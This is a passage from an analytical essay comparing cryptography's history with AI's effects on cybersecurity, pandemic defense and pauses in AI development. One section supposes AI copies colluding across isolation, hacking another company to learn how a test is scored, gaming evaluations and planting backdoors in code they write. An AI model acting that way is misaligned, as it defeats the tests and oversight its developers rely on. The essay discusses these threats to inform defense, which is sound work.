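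Optimists reply that software can update itself. Browsers already do, which is how most web users got post-quantum encryption without noticing. Schneier's condition therefore holds reasonably well for Firefox, but it fails for a hospital scanner that must be retested after any change, or a factory that can install updates only when production stops.

### Organizations that can't keep up

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. In the same survey, 40 percent used two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year. Many such firms seem to assume that attackers won't bother with them, and until recently they were often right, because there were far more vulnerable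 companies than skilled criminals.

AI removes that protection by making each attack cheaper. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and Healey mentions a recent case in which an AI ran the whole extortion. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* reports that total losses have not fallen, attacks on smaller projects are rising exponentially, and attackers mostly adapt faster than defenders. zkSecurity works on cryptocurrency software, where a thief can turn a flaw directly into money, so other fields may be less exposed.

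Small organizations, however, can move their email and records to large providers that have the money and staff to use AI well. Healey expects most of the early benefits to go to these providers' customers and to the "security one percent", the few organizations that can afford first-rate defenses of their own. But he thinks this protection won't reach industrial machinery, medical devices, satellites, home routers and baby monitors. It will also leave most countries dependent on a few American or Chinese companies, and on their governments. In 2026 the US government briefly shut down two of Anthropic's models.

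Ciphers never created this kind of dependence, whereas AI defense looks more like a service that a clinic must keep buying. A clinic that uses AES needs no cryptographer on staff and pays nothing to the cipher's designers, Daemen and Rijmen. Its encryption will keep working even if every company that sells encryption goes bankrupt.

### Deceived users

Even perfect software would not stop an attacker who fools a user, or one who logs in with valid credentials, as happened in the theft of records from the US Office of Personnel Management. According to figures Healey cites, phishing messages written by AI now work better than those written by professional human testers.

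Better design can reduce the damage. A hardware login key works only with the website where it was registered, so a user can't give its secret to a fake site even if he believes the site is real. The key uses a digital signature to make a check that used to depend on the user's attention. Lohn also notes that defenders can slow things down, for instance by requiring a second person to approve a risky action or by limiting how fast anyone can copy files. But somebody must still be able to reset a lost key or approve an urgent payment, and an attacker can try to fool that person. AI may replace some of these people, but attackers can fool AI systems too.

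### Code that grows faster than anyone checks it

The claim that flaws are finite is true of a program that doesn't change. Suppose programmers add 10,000 new bugs a year to the operating system in Anderson's example. At the original cost of testing, the army finds about 10,000 a year, so the total stays at a million and the attacker finds one a year.

If both sides can then test 1,000 times faster, the army works through the backlog until only about 1,000 bugs remain at any time. The attacker still finds one a year, because his search has sped up too. He gains much less from it than before, because the army finds the same bug in about five weeks on average instead of a century. If AI also leads programmers to write ten times as much code of the same quality, he finds ten a year.

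Defenders can avoid this by testing code before they release it, as Carlini and colleagues expect them to. If the army spent its ten billion hours on each year's new code before anyone else could see it, it would miss 0.005 percent of the bugs, so fewer than one in 10,000 would reach users. Developers have this head start only if they delay the release until the testing is done.

Holley also worries that as AI writes more of a program, people may stop understanding it, and its bugs may become more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. He therefore wants critical software, such as browsers and operating systems, to remain comprehensible to people. Companies would have to choose to keep it that way, and competition may push them not to.

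### Does the balance ever move?

Tabarrok's view that the offense-defense balance rarely changes suggests that neither the hopes nor the fears will come true. Attackers and defenders would both get AI and adapt to each other, and computer crime would continue at roughly its old level.

Healey's history partly fits this argument. In January 2003, a self-copying program called SQL Slammer infected nearly every vulnerable machine on the internet in under ten minutes. By one estimate, such worms caused more than $250 billion in losses (in 2025 dollars) between 1999 and 2004. Most spread through flaws in Microsoft's software. The company eventually stopped work on new Windows features for two months and had 8,500 employees learn to write safer code. Worms on that scale became less common, but losses continued as criminals and spies turned to quieter intrusions that relied more on deception.

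After defenders stopped one kind of attack, attackers found others. The same thing happened with ciphers, where the balance shifted toward defenders by a larger factor than in any war, and the NSA turned to stolen keys and weak software. AI could reduce software flaws as Microsoft reduced worms, but on a larger scale. An attacker who can now break into a million phones through one flaw would have to deceive their owners one at a time, or look for organizations that still run old software. Losses from computer crime might stay near their present level, as Tabarrok would predict, even if attacks that can reach everybody at once became rare.

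## Whether the precedent reaches biology and misaligned AI

Software at least resembles a cipher, since programmers design it and can test it before release and replace it when it fails. But many of the worst fears about advanced AI concern engineered diseases, or AI systems that act against the people running them. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the same AI system can favor offense in one field and defense in another. Even if defenders win in software, they could therefore still lose to engineered diseases or misaligned AI.

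### What gave ciphers their advantage

Five features of cryptography did most of the work:

1. The defender designs the thing under attack.
2. A small added cost for the defender multiplies the attacker's work.
3. Anyone can test a design in public before people depend on it.
4. Users can replace a design that fails.
5. The people who hold the key are on the defender's side.

The argument from key length shows only that longer keys multiply the attacker's work, and defenders have lost when one of the other features was missing. Crypto AG's customers, for example, lost their secrets because their adversaries owned the company that designed their machines.

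### A body that nobody can patch

In an interview with Buterin for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, the host Rob Wiblin suggested why AI might favor defenders in software but attackers in biology. If an AI can find a flaw in a program, the program's owners can use the same AI to fix it, because they can change the program almost at will. Nobody can rewrite the genes of eight billion people to remove a weakness that a virus exploits. The closest equivalent to a security update is a vaccine, which works indirectly by training people's existing immune systems. Some viruses, such as HIV, still have no effective vaccine.

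The body has no equivalent of a cryptographic key, the secret number that a cipher can use to shut out everyone who lacks it. People have to breathe air that strangers have exhaled, along with any pathogens it carries.

PauseAI's *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety*, a page by a group that campaigns to halt advanced AI development, adds that a virus copies itself, while people have to make and distribute every dose of vaccine. An attacker who starts an epidemic therefore does no extra work for each further victim. In this respect, a contagious disease is more like Enigma than modern web encryption, because one Enigma solution exposed a whole network for a day, while each web connection has its own key.

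Public testing is also much more dangerous in biology. After Biham and Shamir published their attack on DES-like ciphers, designers could build new ciphers that resisted it. Publishing a recipe for a deadly virus would show every reader how to make it without making anyone less vulnerable to it.

Warning people about a dangerous discovery can spread knowledge of it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found a way to set one off with glass, metal and a battery. Szilard would have wanted other physicists to stop publishing, but to persuade them he would have had to explain why, and each explanation would have revealed the secret to more people.

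### How fast a disease and a vaccine move

Suppose each infected person infects three others five days later, and nobody intervenes. One case leads to 3 new ones, then 9, then 27. The table compares this growth with the timeline of the first Covid-19 vaccines, counting from the day in January 2020 when scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

| Step in the defense | Days after publication | New infections in the latest round, starting from one case |
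|---|---|---|
| Moderna and US government scientists settle on a vaccine design | 2 | 1 |
| The first volunteer gets a dose | about 65 | 1.6 million |
| Britain authorizes a vaccine after large trials | about 325 | The disease ran out of new people months ago |
| Half the world has had at least one dose | about 670 | The same |

The real pandemic moved more slowly, largely because people stayed away from each other, at great cost.

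Designing the vaccine took two days, and nearly all the remaining time went to testing, manufacturing and delivery. An AI system that could design a perfect vaccine in a second would have saved only those two days, unless it also sped up the later steps. An attacker also needs laboratory work, but not safety trials or the consent of the people he infects.

The attacker also starts first. In one of Bostrom's examples, five semi-skilled people work for a year on a biological agent that could kill billions after a single release. The defenders can't begin on a vaccine until somebody notices the outbreak.

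*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* suggests that leading AI developers could protect software by finding its flaws before weaker models do. But it warns that in biotechnology, even superior models may not make up for the attacker's advantage.

Buterin told Wiblin he hopes to cut the time defenders need to sequence a virus and manufacture a vaccine against it to a few days. Local workshops could make the vaccine as a nasal spray, which people could take without a nurse. Nothing like this exists yet, and a vaccine that reaches people within days can't have gone through the usual trials.

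### Protecting buildings instead of bodies

The defenders' best case relies more on physical measures than on vaccines. These measures work against almost any airborne pathogen, including one that nobody has seen before. Filters catch particles regardless of which pathogen they carry. Far-ultraviolet light, which barely penetrates the skin, can kill bacteria and disable viruses in occupied rooms. The filter in an N95 respirator stops at least 95 percent of particles, though air can leak around a mask that fits badly.

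Wiblin conceded that such measures weaken his argument, but he didn't know of any underlying reason defense would win here. One possible reason is that defenders can redesign rooms, though not the lungs of the people in them.

The arithmetic can also favor defenders. R0 is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune yet. It is 3 in the example above, so the twelfth round, after two months, produces about 531,000 new infections. If cleaner air halves R0 to 1.5, the twelfth round produces only 130. The reduction compounds in every round, so halving transmission cuts new infections in the twelfth by a factor of 2^12, or 4,096. This is about as close as biology comes to adding bits to a cryptographic key. If R0 falls below 1, the outbreak dies out.

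Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, estimates how far existing ideas could reduce R0. He supposes that better air quality cuts transmission by a factor of 4, telling people at once when they are infected by a factor of 3, and a general boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. These multiply to 18. He puts the total at perhaps 10 to 20, which he says would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles.

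That is true only near the top of Buterin's range. Measles has an R0 of up to about 18, so a twentyfold reduction would bring it down to 0.9, but a tenfold reduction would leave it at 1.8, and the disease would still spread. The three factors are also his own rough guesses.

Experiments support part of the case. In 2022 Ewan Eadie and colleagues continuously released bacteria into a room-sized chamber and found that far-ultraviolet lamps cut the amount in the air by about 98 percent. But total infections don't fall by as much when only some rooms have cleaner air. In 1941 William Wells and colleagues tested an older kind of ultraviolet lamp in schools in and around Philadelphia. During a measles epidemic, 13 percent of the children without immunity in classrooms with lamps caught the disease, compared with 54 percent of those in classrooms without them. Later trials elsewhere found much smaller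 effects, apparently because children infected each other outside class, for instance on school buses.

Places without lamps or filters, such as buses, limit how far the equipment can reduce total infections. If a fifth of infections happen in such places, equipment that cuts transmission fourfold wherever people install it cuts the total by a factor of only 2.5, and even perfect equipment would cut it only fivefold. Closing the last few gaps matters more than closing the first ones. A browser maker can close a gap for billions of users with one update, but somebody has to buy, install and maintain a lamp in each bus.

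Early detection has a similar weak point. The common PCR test copies a genetic sequence its designers already know, so it can't find an entirely new virus. Finding one requires monitors that read whatever genetic material is in air or sewage. Buterin told Wiblin that defenders would find a modified version of Covid much more easily than an arbitrary new agent.

His estimates also leave out some threats, including mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules. Immune systems might not recognize them. Defenders have a decent plan against diseases that spread through the air in familiar ways, but hardly any of it is in place. An attacker who knows about the plan can also look for a threat it doesn't cover.

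### An adversary that already has the password

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users don't want. A misaligned AI would be more like a message's intended recipient who works for an eavesdropper than like the eavesdropper. It needs access to files and accounts to do useful work, so its owners give it the keys to them. Longer keys wouldn't help against it, just as encryption wouldn't have protected the US personnel office's records from intruders with valid credentials.

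Suppose a company tests the hacking skills of many copies of an AI system and tries to keep each copy isolated. The copies find a way to exchange messages, and some break into another company's computers to learn how the test is scored.

This wouldn't show that AI systems doing ordinary office work would attack anyone, because the copies were taking a hacking test. But if this can happen, defenders can't rely on two assumptions they would like to make.

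Lohn's calculation about layered defenses supports the claim that several safeguards are much stronger than one, but only if the layers fail independently. If a company has a hundred copies of an AI system check each other's work, and the copies can coordinate, their failures are not independent.

The other assumption is that behavior in a test predicts behavior in use. AES works the same way in both, so 25 years of failed attacks are evidence of how well it protects messages today. An AI system that works out how its test is scored can score well without having the property the test was meant to measure.

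The AI may also build the defenses. AI companies already have their systems write much of their software, and a misaligned system could leave itself a way in. That would put the company in roughly the position of Crypto AG's customers. Developers can withdraw a misaligned model, unlike the human body, but they have to notice the problem first, and withdrawing the model doesn't remove code it has already written.

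### Proofs about what an AI can do

Some researchers want to use mathematical guarantees to protect people from AI systems. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that people should build powerful AI so that it provably meets requirements set by humans. No matter how intelligent a system is, it can't do something that a correct proof rules out, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

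David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues describe three parts of such a guarantee in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system stays within the specification as long as the world behaves as the model describes.

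An AI-controlled insulin pump is a simple example. The world model would describe how insulin and food change a patient's blood sugar, and the specification would give the highest and lowest safe levels. The proof would show that no sequence of commands the pump accepts can push blood sugar outside these limits. The AI could write the proof itself, because the verifier would reject a faulty one. People would then have to trust the verifier, the specification and the world model, but not the AI. As with verified software, most of the remaining risk lies in what the specification and the world model leave out.

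Nobody can yet write the specification for a general-purpose AI system. Stating "do no serious harm" mathematically would require a definition of harm and a model of how billions of people react to the system's actions. Cryptographers have a much easier job because they mostly need to specify that someone without the key should learn nothing about the plaintext. Even so, Rabin's security proof for his cipher didn't cover attackers who could get messages decrypted.

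Buterin accepts a version of this objection. He expects AI to remove most dangerous bugs, except those that arise because "human intention is itself very complicated". He thinks the exception doesn't matter much for survival, since everyone can agree that an attacker shouldn't gain full control of the machines that keep people alive.

That seems right about outsiders, but a misaligned AI that already runs those machines doesn't need to break into them, because people chose to give it control. Proofs look most useful for confining an AI system, for example by guaranteeing that it can send data only through one channel that people monitor. To do useful work, the system still has to send something through that channel, and the person who reads it may act on bad advice.

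### Armor or surveillance

Buterin and Bostrom offer nearly opposite general views of dangerous technology. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, restates his program of decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He sorts technologies by whether they make it easier to protect people or to harm them, and wants society to speed up the protective ones, especially those that don't give a central authority more power. His four fields of defense are large-scale physical security, biology, computer security and information. He separates the last two by whether reasonable people would agree on who the attacker is. They usually agree about who is a hacker, but often disagree about who is spreading misinformation.

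Buterin cites encryption and digital signatures as basic examples of computer defense, and he expects the rest of that field to follow them. He also uses cryptography as a tool in the other fields. In his story set in 2042, a new pandemic disappears within two months. Buildings already filter their air heavily, and about 60 percent of people wear masks when their pocket air testers detect the virus and stay home when they test positive. Thousands of people share their testers' readings to show which places are safe, and cryptography keeps anyone from using the readings to track them.

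Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. If so, continued progress will almost certainly bring devastation unless states become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other. He defines devastation as at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He doesn't claim the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

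In Bostrom's terms, strong encryption closed one vulnerability. That is little evidence about the next technology, because he allows for technologies that end up favoring attackers, where "destruction has the advantage even at technological maturity".

The two views differ most on how much a few determined attackers matter. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. If they all worked together to find one AES-128 key, each with a machine that tries 10^18 keys a second, they would need over a billion years to try every key. But in a world without good biological defenses, if each had one chance in a thousand of releasing a pathogen that kills billions, about eight would succeed.

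Bostrom's most drastic remedy is surveillance. He describes a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear around the neck. AI would check the recordings for signs of an attack. He estimates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. He says little about its dangers, which he considers well known.

Buterin rejects this approach because the central authority may itself be the danger, and a powerful AI could take over the system and turn it against people. He would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt down every wolf. The history of cryptography supports his worry about takeover, since intruders took over an existing back door in Juniper's firewalls by changing the key that opened it. But that history doesn't show that biology has enough defenses.

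Buterin's case against catastrophe also depends on conditions that ciphers don't need. He is responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by then, the second strongest can install filters and sensors in buildings. He adds that this defense needn't be perfect, because an AI that is already powerful might not risk an attack that could partly fail. That risk wouldn't deter Bostrom's 8,000 people, who don't care about the consequences for themselves.

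Buterin's plan for biological defense works only if the strongest AI doesn't control local police and health systems, can't hack their defenses, and doesn't persuade people that they don't need any. So his hopes for computer security have to come true first. He also says that defense becomes unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. A cipher doesn't have this weakness, because someone with an ordinary phone can keep a message secret from an intelligence agency with millions of times as much computing power.

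## When progress helps attackers first, and what that says about pausing AI

Even a technology that ends up favoring defenders can do a lot of harm first. Cryptography has been through two long periods in which new capabilities helped attackers before defenders had adapted, and it is now in a third. People on both sides of the debate about pausing AI can cite these periods to support their position.

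### Two transitions that ended and one that hasn't

From the 1930s, machines such as the bombe let governments search through cipher settings on an industrial scale. That period ended roughly in 1977, when the US government published a computer cipher that had no practical shortcut for breaking it. But for decades afterwards, most private messages were sent unencrypted, and intelligence agencies learned to copy and search them in bulk. Today, attackers can record encrypted traffic and wait for a quantum computer that can decrypt it.

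| | Industrial codebreaking | Strong ciphers that few people used | The move to post-quantum schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About 1932 to 1977 | 1977 to about 2020 | 1994 to the 2030s |
| Who was exposed | Armies, navies and diplomats | Nearly everyone who used a phone or the internet | Anyone whose secrets must outlast the old schemes |
| What ended it | A published cipher and cheap computers | Free certificates and encryption by default | Unfinished |

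The dates are debatable. A rich agency could probably try every one of DES's short keys long before 1998, and Crypto AG kept selling rigged machines well after 1977. The second period also looks longer than it was, because the web dates only from the early 1990s.

For much of each period, a working defense already existed. American clerks were using the SIGABA cipher machine during the war, but their government wouldn't show it even to the British. German commanders didn't look for a better machine because they trusted the one they had. Website owners in 2010 could have encrypted every page, but certificates cost money and took effort. Organizations today have post-quantum standards to follow. Most still have no budget for the change and don't fully know where they use cryptography, as Benjamin Vigouroux of the telecommunications company Orange Business says in The Korea Times' *Why the race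 is on to protect encryption from AI and quantum computers* (2026).

### Decades between a defense and its use

Browsers could encrypt web pages from the mid-1990s, but it took about 25 years for nearly all pages to arrive encrypted. Other cryptographic transitions have also been slow. The complete move from Triple DES to AES took 23 years, according to a NIST paper cited by Qryptonic (2025), a company that sells help with such transitions. When researchers produced the first SHA-1 collision in 2017, 12 years after the theoretical attack, one in five websites still relied on SHA-1, according to SandboxAQ's *A Close Call*. Dustin Moody, a cryptographer at NIST, told The Korea Times that past transitions have taken 10 to 15 years. *The Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition* (LaMacchia, Campagna and Gropp, 2025) adds that those transitions were simpler than the current move to post-quantum cryptography.

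Post-quantum key exchange has spread much faster. *Prepping for post-quantum* (2025), by Christopher Patton and Peter Schwabe of Cloudflare, reported that over 35 percent of human web traffic on the company's network used it. By December 2026 the share was 73 percent. Browser updates made this easy, but a gas meter with a fixed public key can't be upgraded that way.

Choosing the new schemes was also slow. Thirty years passed between Shor's algorithm and the first standards. The NSA didn't announce the need for a transition until 2015, and NIST's contest took another eight years. On the web, choosing the schemes took longer than installing them has so far. This matters for the argument about pausing because AI might greatly speed up the choice of schemes but do much less to speed up their installation in devices like the meter.

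### Why stopping halfway could be worse

Suppose one level of technology carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe each year, and the next level is safe. A society that takes five years to get through the dangerous level runs a total risk of nearly 10 percent. Getting through it in two years would reduce that to about 4 percent.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) make this argument about technology in general. They think faster progress may raise the risk in any given year but typically lowers the total, partly because people spend less time at each level of technology. The abstract of a later version, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), adds that stagnation is not safe if any risky technology already exists, since progress also brings solutions sooner.

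Bostrom makes the same point about AI in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He lists many ways a pause could backfire, including by leaving the world exposed for longer to dangers from existing AI that more advanced AI could have helped reduce. But he favors speed mainly for medical reasons rather than defensive ones. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects a superintelligent AI to save many such people. He also favors a short pause once the most advanced systems exist but before their full release, because researchers can learn most by studying the systems themselves.

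In the reworked version of Anderson's bug-hunting example, the attacker benefits most at an intermediate stage of progress. When testing is 100 times cheaper than at the start, he has 37 usable bugs after a year, more than at any other level of testing. If progress stops there and both sides keep testing at the same rate, he has 27 after two years and 15 after three, and the number falls below one only in the seventh year. If testing instead becomes another ten times cheaper after the first year, the number falls below one about seven months later. Stopping at the worst moment therefore adds about five years of exposure.

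Even if AI progress paused, defenders could still keep fixing bugs with the existing tools. If nobody added new bugs, they would eventually remove nearly all of the old ones.

All these arguments assume that the technology favors defense once it matures. If advanced biology favors the attacker, hurrying through the dangerous intermediate period leads to a more dangerous one.

### Time to install

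Anderson's example also assumes that everyone installs each fix at once. A stronger model can find a flaw in an hour, but it can't make a factory stop production to install the fix. PauseAI calls the time between the discovery of an exploit and its repair the "window of vulnerability". It notes that patches can take months to reach users and concludes that people should not build the technology at all. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that a long pause would let people be careful instead of rushing, and that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

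The history of ciphers offers this side good evidence. The thieves who robbed TJX in 2005 got in through WEP two years after its replacement went on sale, and the makers of Flame forged their certificate more than a year after researchers had publicly forged one by exploiting MD5. In both cases the defenders could have protected themselves with existing technology, but they needed time and a reason to adopt it.

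Whether a pause helps depends on how people use it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates this for a different danger, people losing control of AI. His figures are based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they illustrate the argument rather than measure the actual risk. In these estimates, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent if development proceeds at full speed. It falls to 2 percent if the leading lab first spends a year on safety research alone, then gives that research all the computing power it can spare. But if safety research achieves nothing, one rule Gan studies, which delays the end of development by a year, raises the chance by 5.4 percentage points.

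The timing of a pause also matters in Gan's model. A year-long pause at the start of development can lower the risk slightly even if nobody learns anything during it, because the lab has more computing power when it resumes and gets through the most dangerous stages faster. The same pause raises the risk if it begins after about month 13 of the 18 that development would normally take. Gan warns that the benefit of an early pause could disappear if the rush afterwards is dangerous.

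Installing new schemes plays the same role in cryptography as safety research does in Gan's model. Organizations that spend a year replacing their old schemes become safer, but those that put it off end up with more recorded traffic that attackers could later decrypt.

### One more year for the post-quantum migration

If nobody developed an AI system better at cryptanalysis than the existing ones for one year after December 2026, engineers would still keep building quantum computers, and intelligence agencies would keep recording traffic. The pause would protect only against new mathematical discoveries, such as a fast way to break elliptic curves on an ordinary computer or a quantum attack that needs far fewer resources.

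Defenders would get a lot done on the web. If post-quantum key exchange kept spreading at its recent rate, it would cover nearly all human traffic on Cloudflare's network. Signatures would take longer. According to heise online's *Cloudflare aims for full quantum security by 2029*, Cloudflare plans to switch the signatures on visitors' connections in mid-2027, those on company networks in early 2028, and the rest by 2029. For most other organizations, a year is only 7 to 10 percent of the time Moody says a transition takes.

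A simplified migration shows how much a pause could help. Suppose organizations replace a tenth of their systems each year for ten years, and an AI system finds a practical attack on the old encryption scheme at the end of the fourth year. At that point, 60 percent of systems are still vulnerable. If a pause delays the discovery by a year, only 50 percent are. Attackers could still read all the data they had recorded under the old scheme, but it would be a year more out of date.

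That assumes people work just as hard when nothing frightens them, and history suggests they don't. DES stayed in use for twenty years after critics called its key too short, until EFF built a machine that found a DES key. Patton and Schwabe trace the spread of web encryption to the 2013 revelations of mass surveillance. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* reports that Google revised its own timetable after improving the quantum attack on elliptic curves, and that Cloudflare followed. If organizations replaced systems at half the usual rate during a quiet year, the pause would lower the vulnerable share by only five points, to 55 percent.

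Defenders would also lose some review during the year. NIST is still choosing additional signature schemes, and HAWK was a candidate until Claude found its weakness. If an AI system doesn't find such a flaw until after the scheme becomes a standard, many organizations have to switch twice. In the simplified migration, each year that a flaw in the new scheme stays hidden adds another tenth of all systems to those that need a second replacement. The year therefore saves up to ten percentage points of exposure if the old scheme fails, but adds ten points of repeated work if the new one fails. It also adds exposure if somebody outside the pause finds the new scheme's flaw first.

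LaMacchia and colleagues argue that a scheme needs more research once it becomes a standard, because people gain confidence in it by trying to break it. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack cryptography for the same reason. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, goes further in The Free Press Journal, saying that AI should help design future standards if Anthropic's results hold.

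How much a pause would hurt defenders depends on what stops. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue, the supporter of a pause points out that companies could stop training new models and keep running the ones they have. Claude could then still check NIST's candidates and search old programs for forgotten uses of RSA, and defenders would lose only what a stronger model might have added. Attackers could also keep using the existing models.

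An extra year would also leave a hospital further behind if it spent the time buying scanners with fixed RSA keys. The NSA warns, in guidance quoted by Matishak and Martin, that buying systems without quantum-resistant protection could create lasting weaknesses and force owners to replace hardware later.

### Who would stop, and what would they stop?

The supporter in the Astral Codex Ten dialogue admits that China might refuse to join a pause, or might agree and then cheat. Bostrom adds that work could move underground, or into military programs under a national security exemption.

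Cryptanalysis is an especially hard case for a pause, because a codebreaking agency gains most from an attack that nobody else knows about. It has every reason to keep working and to hide that work. If public researchers stopped and the agencies didn't, the public would again trust ciphers that somebody can break, and nobody would warn them.

Limits on chips are easier to check than limits on ideas, but they weaken with time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a trend in which the computation needed to train an AI to a given level falls to a third each year. If that continued for five years, developers could do with one chip what once took 243. It warns that limiting chips alone would let AI keep improving through better algorithms.

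A pause that stopped only research on attacks would be hard to define. The same set of papers from Anthropic lowered confidence in structured lattices and raised it in unstructured ones, and nobody could have known beforehand which result a given week of work would produce. The model that found 271 flaws for Mozilla to fix was also far better than its predecessor at writing attacks on Firefox.

Decisions about disclosure are difficult for a similar reason. In November, when outside cryptographers knew about the lattice attack but the public did not, some experts complained that the lack of information was causing undue panic online and in boardrooms, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Kobeissi asked why Anthropic had left it to "random folks like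 me" to reassure people. The December warning gave no details either, and Bitcoin fell nearly 14 percent the next day.

Publishing everything would have ended the November rumors at no risk, because nobody can run the lattice attack. But a full description of a practical attack would give criminals years to use it. A software company can often release a fix along with the news of a flaw, but nobody can replace a public-key scheme in a week. A possible compromise is to do what Google did, which was to withhold the improved circuits and prove only that they existed. That was enough to make defenders move their deadlines, though other researchers published comparable circuits within months.

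### Evidence that would favor each side

The case against pausing would be stronger if AI sped up installation as much as discovery, for instance by finding every use of RSA in a bank's old programs and safely rewriting them. It would also be stronger if different models searching the same software kept finding the same flaws, which would suggest that few are left and that the dangerous period for defenders is nearly over. Proof that a rival would continue despite a pause would strengthen the case too.

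The case for a pause would be stronger if someone found a practical way to use ordinary computers to break a cryptographic scheme that most devices can't quickly replace. It would also be stronger if there were signs that the danger grows with each new model while repairs get no faster. A reliable way to check that other countries had stopped would remove the most common objection to a pause.

The value of extra time also depends on whether organizations would use it. The months after the December 2026 warning provide a rough test. If companies order replacements and set budgets much faster than they did before the warning, they are acting out of alarm, and a quiet year would achieve less than its supporters hope. If the pace barely changes, the limit is probably staff, suppliers and the life of the equipment, and extra time would help with those.
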